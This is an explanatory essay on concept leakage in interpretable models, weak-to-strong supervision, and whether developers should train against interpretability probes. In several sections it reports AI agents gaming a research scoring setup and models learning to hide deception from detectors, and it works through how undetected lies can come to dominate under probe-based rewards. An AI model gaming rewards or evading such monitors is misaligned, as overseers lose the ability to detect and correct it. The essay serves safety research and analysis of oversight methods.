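Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on a concept called "stable income". Applicants whose income is stable score 0.8 if they live in the north and 0.9 if they live in the south. Both scores round to "yes", which is correct. If the concept has a weight of 10 and the other terms add up to −8, the total is 0 for the northerner and 1 for the southerner, giving approval probabilities of 50% and 73%. A loan officer reading the explanation would see "stable income" as the reason in both cases, even though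 the difference between them comes from region.

Concept leakage occurs when a model's concept scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named for. Useful extra information usually improves the prediction, so training the whole model together encourages leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps it predict "male". Leakage is hard to notice because it does not directly harm performance.

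The usual check on a concept layer is concept accuracy, the share of concepts that the model labels correctly. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, point out that this measure cannot detect leakage. For example, there might be four equally common outcomes, A to D, and a concept that is present only in C and D. If a model gives the concept scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 for A, B, C and D, every score is right when rounded to yes or no, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the score identifies the outcome exactly, while the true concept only narrows it to two possibilities.

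The 2023 paper also points out that a correct name can still mean something different to the reader, a problem no score can settle. A pathologist knows what "intraepithelial" means, but most patients don't. Labels from an existing dataset may follow a definition the reader doesn't share.

### From two digits to all ten

In a well-known early demonstration, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten 4s and 5s only. They then showed it the other eight digits and tried to predict whether each was odd or even from the two concept scores alone. Neither concept should help with a 3 or an 8, but the predictions were much better than chance.

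In 2022 Marconato, Passerini and Teso, in *GlanceNets*, repeated the experiment and measured leakage as

leakage = 2 × | accuracy − ½ |

so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored about 28%, which corresponds to 64% accuracy. Their own design, called a GlanceNet, scored about 2%, or 51% accuracy.

The improvement came mostly from rejecting unfamiliar images. A GlanceNet learns where each class typically sits in concept space and how to redraw an image from its internal representation. It rejects an image as unfamiliar if the image is too far from every typical position or the redrawing is too poor. The model rejected about 85% of the new digits, and the experiment gave those a random answer. Without the rejection step, leakage returned to about 30%. So the two concepts still carried information about other digits, and the rejection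 step prevented its use on unfamiliar images.

Marconato and colleagues explain why more careful labeling does not help. In their account, leakage arises when some properties of the data vary during training while others stay fixed, and the two groups are related. A 4 shares strokes and angles with other digits, so the better a score captures "4", the more information it carries about digits the model has never seen. A second experiment used drawings of simple shapes whose position barely changed during training. The test task depended only on position, and the ordinary model's leakage was 80%.

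Rejecting unfamiliar inputs is sensible, but it does not fix the "stable income" explanation, because northern and southern applicants are both familiar. Another remedy, the hard concept bottleneck, rounds every score to 0 or 1 before the prediction. That would remove the difference between 0.8 and 0.9, but it usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

### Measuring the leak

Newer measures compare the information in a predicted concept with the information in its true value. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines two. With I(a, b) as the mutual information between a and b, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, they are, up to scaling:

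- concepts-task leakage = I(predicted concept, outcome) − I(true concept, outcome)
- interconcept leakage = I(predicted concept i, predicted concept j) − I(true concept i, true concept j)

In the example with outcomes A to D, the true concept carries 1 bit about the outcome and the score carries 2, so concepts-task leakage is 1 bit. The second measure detects concepts that have absorbed information about each other.

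The score in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* is based on predictive accuracy. The researcher ranks the concepts by their true relevance to the outcome, from least to most, and compares how well growing groups of learned and true concepts predict the outcome. The score rises above zero if learned concepts that should be irrelevant predict the outcome well.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested another information-based measure on artificial data where they controlled the amount of leakage. The measure followed the trends they expected, but its stability depended on which classifier they used to estimate the information. They leave tests on real datasets to future work.

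*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies the first two measures to four designs, each trained once:

| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concepts | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The concept-embedding design represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score to recover accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that this extra capacity tends to amplify leakage. The results in the table are consistent with this, but one training run per design is weak evidence.

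The energy-based model in the last row leaks almost nothing because it predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept scores therefore don't explain its answer. A low leakage score is good news only when the model predicts from the concepts, which requires a separate check.

### A second black box

A self-explaining neural network also learns to set the weights. One part of the network turns the input into concept scores, and another calculates how much each score should count for that input. The prediction is still a weighted sum of the scores, so the network looks like a linear model that adapts to each case.

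*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) argues that self-explaining networks add little. An ordinary network already has one black box, because it ends with a weighted sum of features that nobody can name. A self-explaining network learns its features in much the same opaque way and adds "a second black box" for the weights. Suppose its explanation for refusing a loan is that "concept 7" scored 3.0 and had a weight of −0.8. A reader can check the multiplication but cannot find out what concept 7 is, or why its weight was −0.8 in this case and +0.2 in the next.

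The criticism applies best to networks that learn their concepts without labels. When the concepts are labeled, the network's concept predictions have at least been checked against the labels, though leakage limits how much that check shows.

Their own design, PiNets, keeps the learned weights but multiplies them by features that people chose and understand, such as the pixels of an image. They acknowledge that this moves the black box instead of removing it, because how the network produces the weights is still unexplained. They also found that an explanation can be useless even when the prediction is computed directly from it. One version of PiNets classified images of simple shapes accurately, but the pixels it marked as important were barely better than random at locating the shapes. Its decoder, the part that produces the weights, was too simple to represent positions, so the network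 encoded its answer in a meaningless pattern of weights, a problem that a better decoder fixed.

### Language models with a concept layer

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues extended concept layers to language models that classify and generate text. They report that the classifiers match and sometimes beat ordinary models, and that people can use the concept neurons to detect harmful content and steer what the generator writes.

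Generation is harder to route through named concepts, because no list covers everything a sentence needs. Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs released in 2026, has the largest set of named concepts among the models discussed here. It shows how much of a prediction can bypass the named concepts. The figures that follow are Guide Labs' own.

Steerling splits the list of numbers behind each next-word prediction into three parts:

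h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of 33,732 named concepts, u is a weighted sum of 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model developed, and ε is the residual, meaning whatever k and u miss. The model's last step is linear, so each part's contribution to a word's score can be calculated exactly.

The three parts always add up to the original list because the residual, ε, is defined as whatever the other two leave out. Unless someone edits a concept, the split doesn't change the model's output. The sum would be just as exact if the concepts were meaningless and the model relied entirely on the residual. Guide Labs' researchers call such a result "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". To discourage it, they randomly drop the residual during training so that the model can't depend on it.

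They then measure how much of each prediction goes through concepts:

concept contribution = ( |k| + |u| ) / ( |k| + |u| + |ε| )

where each term is that part's contribution to the word's score. Steerling's average is 0.876, so about 12% goes through the residual. The formula counts unnamed concepts along with named ones, however, so it gives no lower limit on the share that a person could read. The named share could be 80% or 8%. After the last stage of training, the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each prediction, so up to four fifths of the entries in an explanation can be unnamed.

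Because the measure uses absolute values, it also counts contributions that cancel each other. If named concepts add 5 to a word's score, unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 10 ÷ 11, or 91%, even though the first two cancel and the final score comes entirely from the residual. Reporting the named contribution alone, with its sign, would be more informative.

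The team tried removing the residual from a smaller model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Concept contribution rose to 100% by construction, but the model became worse at language, so the team kept the residual. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it.

It is also unclear how much the named concepts leak. Each concept label covers a passage of roughly 150 tokens or more (256 for mathematics and code) and records only that the concept appears somewhere in it, so the label does not determine the model's scores for individual words. During most of training, the team often replaced the model's concept scores with the correct ones to stop the scores from absorbing other information. They phased this out in the final stage because no correct scores are available when people use the model. Their published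 metrics include how accurately the model detects concepts and how independent the named and unnamed parts are, but neither measures leakage within a named concept.

Guide Labs checked its concept names with people. Annotators saw lists of words that are unusually common in passages with a given label and wrote their own names for the lists. They found a recognisable concept 55% of the time and judged 17% of the lists incoherent. In a separate blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the company's labels scored 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people scored 3.50. This is good evidence that the labels suit the training passages, but it does not establish what the model's own score for a concept measures. In the closest check on that, a language model rated how well the words that each concept promotes fit the concept's name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

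Steering is a more direct test, because if a concept's name is accurate, pushing that concept should make the model write about the named subject. When the team pushed concepts in the first finished version, roughly a third never became active, however hard the push. The team attributes this to the lack of such pushes in training. After they added some to training, the average score for how strongly the target concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

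### How the error reaches the other model

In the explanation arrangement, the error arises after the two models have been matched. The bridge penalties compare the full sparse model with the dense one and don't depend on the circuit that a person later reads. Suppose the bridge is perfect, so the sparse model matches the dense one on every prompt. A researcher could still prune the sparse model on opposite-gender prompts, infer the wrong rule from the resulting circuit, and report that the dense model will fail on sentences about two women. That report would be false even though every alignment measure supports the bridge.

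The opposite mistake would be worse. If pruning removes the part of the sparse model that responds to a rare trigger, the remaining circuit looks harmless, and a safety reviewer could conclude that the dense model has no such trigger. Testing the circuit's prediction on the dense model would quickly catch the false alarm about two women, but it would catch the missing trigger only if someone thought to include that trigger in the test.

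Supervision can build the error into the black box. Suppose the lender's leaky model is the frozen glass box, and a larger network is trained with a penalty for disagreeing with it. The glass box approves otherwise identical applicants 50% of the time in the north and 73% in the south, and the network has to learn that difference to reduce the penalty. It can do so using the postcode, without any concept called "stable income". An auditor who consulted the glass box to find out why the network treats the regions differently would read that southerners have more stable incomes.

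Xiong and colleagues correct the glass box first by removing harmful concepts, but this helps only if the concepts' names can be trusted. The auditor could delete a concept called "region" and find that nothing changed, because the regional information was in "stable income". Deleting "stable income" would remove the leak, but also a legitimate reason for lending.

The glass box has to be checked before the network is trained to agree with it, because that training also removes the disagreements that could expose a leak.

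## Could a readable model supervise a frontier model in training?

A lender can check a small glass box before training a larger network to agree with it. Frontier models are the most capable language models of their time, and no existing glass box can do most of what they do. Any readable supervisor would therefore be weaker than its student, and long training would give the student many chances to exploit the supervisor's mistakes.

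### What sparse models could contribute

Because weight-sparse models cost so much to train, Gao and colleagues suggest two projects that stop short of making a whole frontier model readable.

One option is to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3. Researchers would study them as biologists study fruit flies, in the hope that transformers of every size rely on the same small mechanisms, such as the one for closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. They could use a catalogue of these mechanisms to decide what to look for in a frontier model. Bridges between the readable models and dense models would also help researchers study how dense models pack several functions into the same neurons. But a model at the level of GPT-3 is bad at making long plans and probably can't recognise a safety test, so the catalogue would lack the mechanisms for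 these abilities, which worry safety reviewers most.

The other project is to train a bridged sparse model to match a frontier model only on a narrow, important set of tasks, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. Gao and colleagues think this could help with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Refusal is probably the easiest of the three to isolate. A developer can collect thousands of requests that the model refuses and similar ones that it answers. The sparse circuit might show that the model reacts to a few alarming words instead of the person's intent, and a reviewer could test this by rewording the requests. Deception is much harder to isolate because it can happen in a conversation about anything, and nobody has a full collection of a model's lies. If a sparse model matched the frontier model on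 staged lies, that would not show that it matches on other lies.

Even if the training worked, Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behavior in capable models to be extremely large, so people might need AI systems to read them. They also accept that capable models may do some tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

Both projects would only explain dense models. To turn the second project into supervision, a developer would freeze the sparse model and penalise the frontier model for departing from it. That would help only if a stronger model can learn something useful from a weaker one's judgments.

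### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with ordinary, opaque language models. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

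PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 70%, the PGR is 0.5.

GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on 22 language tasks. Adding a loss term that rewarded GPT-4 for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Results were poor on reward modelling (predicting which chatbot answers people prefer), the task closest to supervising a real assistant.

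Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the student has already learned. A model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked, so imperfect labels only have to draw that out. They also name two ways their experiment may be easier than the real problem. Large models learn from human text, which contains human-level answers, but nobody has written down superhuman ones. And a future model may predict people so well that it learns to imitate its supervisor's mistakes. A readable supervisor could make such imitation more likely, since a short rule is easy to learn.

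These results count against using a strong alignment loss with a weak supervisor. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has an alignment loss of zero and a PGR of zero. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, prove a bound that makes the same point:

student's error ≤ (√(supervisor's error) + √(disagreement))²

The supervisor's error, the student's error and the disagreement between them are all average squared differences between rewards, measured on responses from the weak model. If the supervisor's error is 0.04 and the two models never disagree, the student's error is at most 0.04. If their disagreement is 0.01, the limit rises to 0.09, even if the student disagreed only where the supervisor was wrong. Low disagreement therefore guarantees only that the student is about as good as the supervisor, which is a weak guarantee for a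 frontier model.

### Where this work stands in 2026

Later research has clarified when a student can outperform its supervisor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examined hundreds of checkpoints saved while language models were pretrained on raw text, and found that this ability appeared fairly abruptly. In the paper's mathematical model, the student first improves and then stalls at a limit set by the supervisor's systematic errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that weakly supervised students still trail models trained on correct labels. Its method learns which of the supervisor's labels to trust, because confidently wrong ones can wreck training when the inputs change.

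A simple readable rule tends to be biased, like the linear credit model that marks down a whole postcode. But because the rule is readable, a person may be able to find the bias and switch off the supervision in the cases it affects.

Osooli and colleagues measured the share of the student's errors in which the student is confidently wrong while the supervisor is close to undecided. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the student's confidence in the right answer must be below 0.4 and the supervisor's between 0.4 and 0.6. They call this "blind-spot deception", although it does not measure intent. Across four training methods and two datasets of human preferences, this share was most strongly associated with how much the student's own scores varied. They suggest using that variation as an early warning.

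*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods to predict chat preferences and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they found ways to cheat. On maths problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it could score well without using the supervisor. Tests on new tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The best idea also worked on new maths and code tasks, while another worked on maths but failed on code. When the team tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain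 was half a point, which was within the noise. The idea used the student's initial judgements to correct the weak labels, and on production data those judgements were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting them would help.

A weak supervisor can be useful when the student can already answer correctly and the supervisor's errors are not too systematic. It can also handle easy checks, such as whether a coding agent deleted a failing test. But it cannot determine whether a new encryption scheme has a subtle flaw if finding the flaw takes more skill than it has. This limit remains when the supervisor is readable, although people can then see it.

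### Rewards from the model's own features

A supervisor needs less knowledge of its own if it can use what the stronger model knows. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. They used probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Their training process works like this:

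1. The model writes a long answer to a factual question. One probe marks each checkable claim and another estimates the chance that it is false.
2. If the chance is high, a separate prompt asks the model to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. The team runs the model's reply through a frozen copy of the original model. A third probe scores retractions from the copy's activations, and a fourth scores corrections.
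4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by the frozen model's ratings for legibility and substance, so gibberish that fools a probe earns little.

The team trained the probes to imitate the grading of Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which labeled the training examples with the help of web search. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,818 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,064 with Gemini.

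False claims fell by 58%, but only 10 points of that reduction came from the trained model's ordinary answers being more truthful. Another 35 points came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer as the model writes it, which makes the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the false claims that those replies fix. The full reduction also depends on generating 32 replies to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose among them. With the same monitoring and inserted replies, the untrained model made roughly 31% fewer false claims, so monitoring without training gave about half of the benefit.

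The experiment shows that activations can hold information that a model fails to report. When the team generated 256 replies per claim, using the probes to choose among them beat using Gemma's own written ratings by nearly 15 percentage points. There is also decent evidence that the model had not simply learned to fool the probes. It made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), and the reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations. Scores on most standard benchmarks barely moved, though one general-knowledge test fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The final evaluation used the same grader, Gemini, and the same prompts as the probe training, so a falsehood that Gemini accepts could pass both. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

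A probe is only partly a glass box. It is small, and people can see which words it weights most, but its output is a single number computed from features that nobody has fully named. It is more like one score in a concept bottleneck than a decision tree, and like that score, it can carry information beyond the concept it is meant to measure.

### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire has a larger ambition, which it calls intentional design. It wants to break each training update into labeled parts and keep only some of them. At present, a model learns everything its training data teaches, wanted or not. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) gives the example of maths solutions written in pirate slang, which teach a model both the maths and the slang.

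Its simplest version uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. The score for feature i is

score(i) = average over tokens of aᵢ × (vᵢ · g)

where aᵢ is how active the feature is, vᵢ is its direction in the model's activations and g is the gradient, the direction in which training pushes those activations. A large score means that the example would change the feature a lot. A person could then ask for the maths without the pirate slang, or a language model with a written set of principles could make such choices for every example.

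Deleting the pirate direction from the update does not work, because the data still rewards pirate slang and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire therefore tries "not to fight" training, and reports that other algorithms can select what a model learns, so far for fairly simple behaviors. One of the large unsolved problems it lists is that a feature's meaning can drift during training, so its label may become inaccurate. Labels that are incomplete from the start, like the "sports" concept that also encoded gender, would cause a similar problem.

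Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) make a related proposal about institutions in *Interpretability as Alignment*. They want developers to build models from separable, sparsely connected modules and to keep permanent records of internal states, so that auditors, certifiers and insurers have something to check. They report no experiments. In one table, they rate interpretability as more scalable than training on human ratings, which is hard to believe, since they concede that interpretability work doesn't scale to frontier models, which developers already train on human ratings.

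### The case against training on the verdict

Many safety researchers think that developers should never train on interpretability signals. Steven Byrnes summarises their argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", and Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 called the practice "the Most Forbidden Technique". Mowshowitz argues that developers need interpretability to detect misbehaviour. If they penalise whatever the tool detects, they teach the model to avoid detection and lose the tool when they most need it.

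How quickly this happens depends on how the verdict enters training. If a developer adds a probe's output to the loss and calculates gradients through the probe, every weight gets an instruction for lowering the probe's score. The easiest change may be to store the same information where the probe doesn't pick it up. Reinforcement learning is less direct. The basic update is

update ∝ average of [ reward × gradient of log p(text) ]

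where p(text) is the probability that the model gives to the text it wrote. The probe affects only the reward, which makes whole pieces of text more or less likely, so the update contains no instruction for hiding anything from the probe. It can still favor text that happens to fool the probe.

Suppose 90% of a model's answers are honest, 9.9% are lies that a probe detects and 0.1% are lies that it misses. Honest answers earn a reward of 1, detected lies earn 0, and undetected lies earn 1.2 because users like them better. Each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by its reward, then rescales the total to 100%. The detected lies vanish after one round, and the probe detects nothing from then on. The undetected lies start out 900 times rarer than honest answers but overtake them in round 38. If they also earned 1, they would stay 900 times rarer.

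The danger therefore depends heavily on whether undetected misbehavior earns more reward than good behavior. In the Goodfire experiment it probably didn't, since admitting uncertainty is easy and was well rewarded. Prasad and colleagues think learning the behavior was easier for the model than evading the probe, but they allow that this could change with more training.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) trained models against deception detectors in a realistic coding setting and found that some stayed honest while others learned to conceal their deception. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reported that training with lie detectors reduces deception under three conditions: the detector catches most lies, the model learns from existing responses rather than generating new ones during training, and a strong penalty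 keeps it close to the original model. The example above suggests why these conditions help. A sensitive detector leaves fewer undetected lies to reward, a model that learns from existing responses is less likely to find new ones, and the penalty discourages shifts towards unusual answers.

### Byrnes's conditional defence

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models, unless interpretability someday becomes thorough enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers a long shot. His defence covers a different design, modeled on the human brain.

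Byrnes starts from compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. He infers that the brain's reward system responds to beliefs and is therefore a kind of interpretability system. But in his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and it updates beliefs when predictions fail and desires in response to rewards. Feeling bad about a friend may make someone want to help, but it doesn't directly change the belief that the friend is suffering. The reward therefore doesn't directly push beliefs into a form that the reward system can't detect.

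Byrnes's main condition is that rewards must not directly update the part of the system that the interpretability tool examines. Language models do not meet this condition because the same weights store both their knowledge and their behavioral tendencies. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested sending updates from interpretability rewards only to the parameters responsible for desires, but noted that such parameters may not exist.

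On 13 February, about nine days after publishing, Byrnes added a second condition. Suppose the system already has two plans for deceiving someone, one that triggers a deception alarm and one that doesn't. If it happens to try the second, the reward will make it more likely to do so again. Separating beliefs from desires stops rewards from directly creating the undetectable plan, but it doesn't stop them from reinforcing one that already exists. Partly successful versions could also lead the system to such a plan step by step. People get around their own compassion in a similar way, for example by avoiding news that would upset them. Byrnes calls the approach "not-obviously-doomed" and accepts that it might not work at all.

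The frozen copy in the Goodfire experiment meets the main condition in a limited way. Training never changes the copy, so it cannot change what the probe reads from a given text. Training can only change which texts the model writes, and that is the weakness in Byrnes's correction.

A frozen copy also stops learning, unlike the beliefs in Byrnes's design. This hardly matters when a model is trained for 360 steps to make fewer false claims. But if reinforcement learning made a frontier model much better at programming, the copy would have to judge code it couldn't understand. It would then be a weak supervisor with the same blind spots as the others.

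### A training signal, a filter or a separate check

Developers can also use a readable model's evaluation without rewarding the frontier model for passing it. The options differ in how much they push the frontier model towards fooling the readable model.

Using the readable model's verdict as a term in the loss or reward has the strongest influence, because it affects the frontier model at every training step. It is also the only option that directly teaches a behavior, including one for which no good examples exist in advance. However, a good score afterwards is weak evidence of good behavior, because the model was trained to achieve that score. If a developer trained a frontier model to match a sparse model of refusal, agreement between the two could no longer serve as independent evidence in a safety case.

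A filter applies the verdict to the training data before the model learns from it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) gives an example. After training on preferred and rejected answers, the open language model OLMo 2 7B had begun to comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse, if they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the difference in activations between complying and refusing answers to get a single direction. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected answers matched that direction.

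Removing the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, and retraining cut the harmful behavior by 63% without hurting performance on three other tests. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut it by 78% but slightly lowered maths scores. Once the team had built the probe, ranking the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model judge. Both alternatives did better than the probe when the team removed only a small number of pairs.

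Filtering puts much less pressure on the model to evade the probe because it never rewards the model for doing so. Some pressure remains, since any bad examples that survive are ones the probe missed, and the model may learn from them a form of the behavior that the probe also misses. Filtering also requires data that exists before training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its data during training, and discarding flagged answers at every step would bring back most of the pressure of a reward.

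A check that developers never train on puts the least pressure on a model to evade it, so it keeps its value as evidence. But it doesn't improve the model, and it can still lose that value if developers keep retraining until a model passes. Suppose a check misses 10% of deceptive models, and a flawed training process produces a deceptive model every time. After 10 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

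Goodfire suggests using some interpretability tools for training and different ones for testing. Training tools have to use little compute, while a test before release can take much longer and use AI agents that investigate the model. Goodfire admits that the split is still hypothetical and that the tools may rely on the same assumptions, such as how networks store concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade others too. A safety case that relies on such a test should include the number of earlier versions of the model that failed it.
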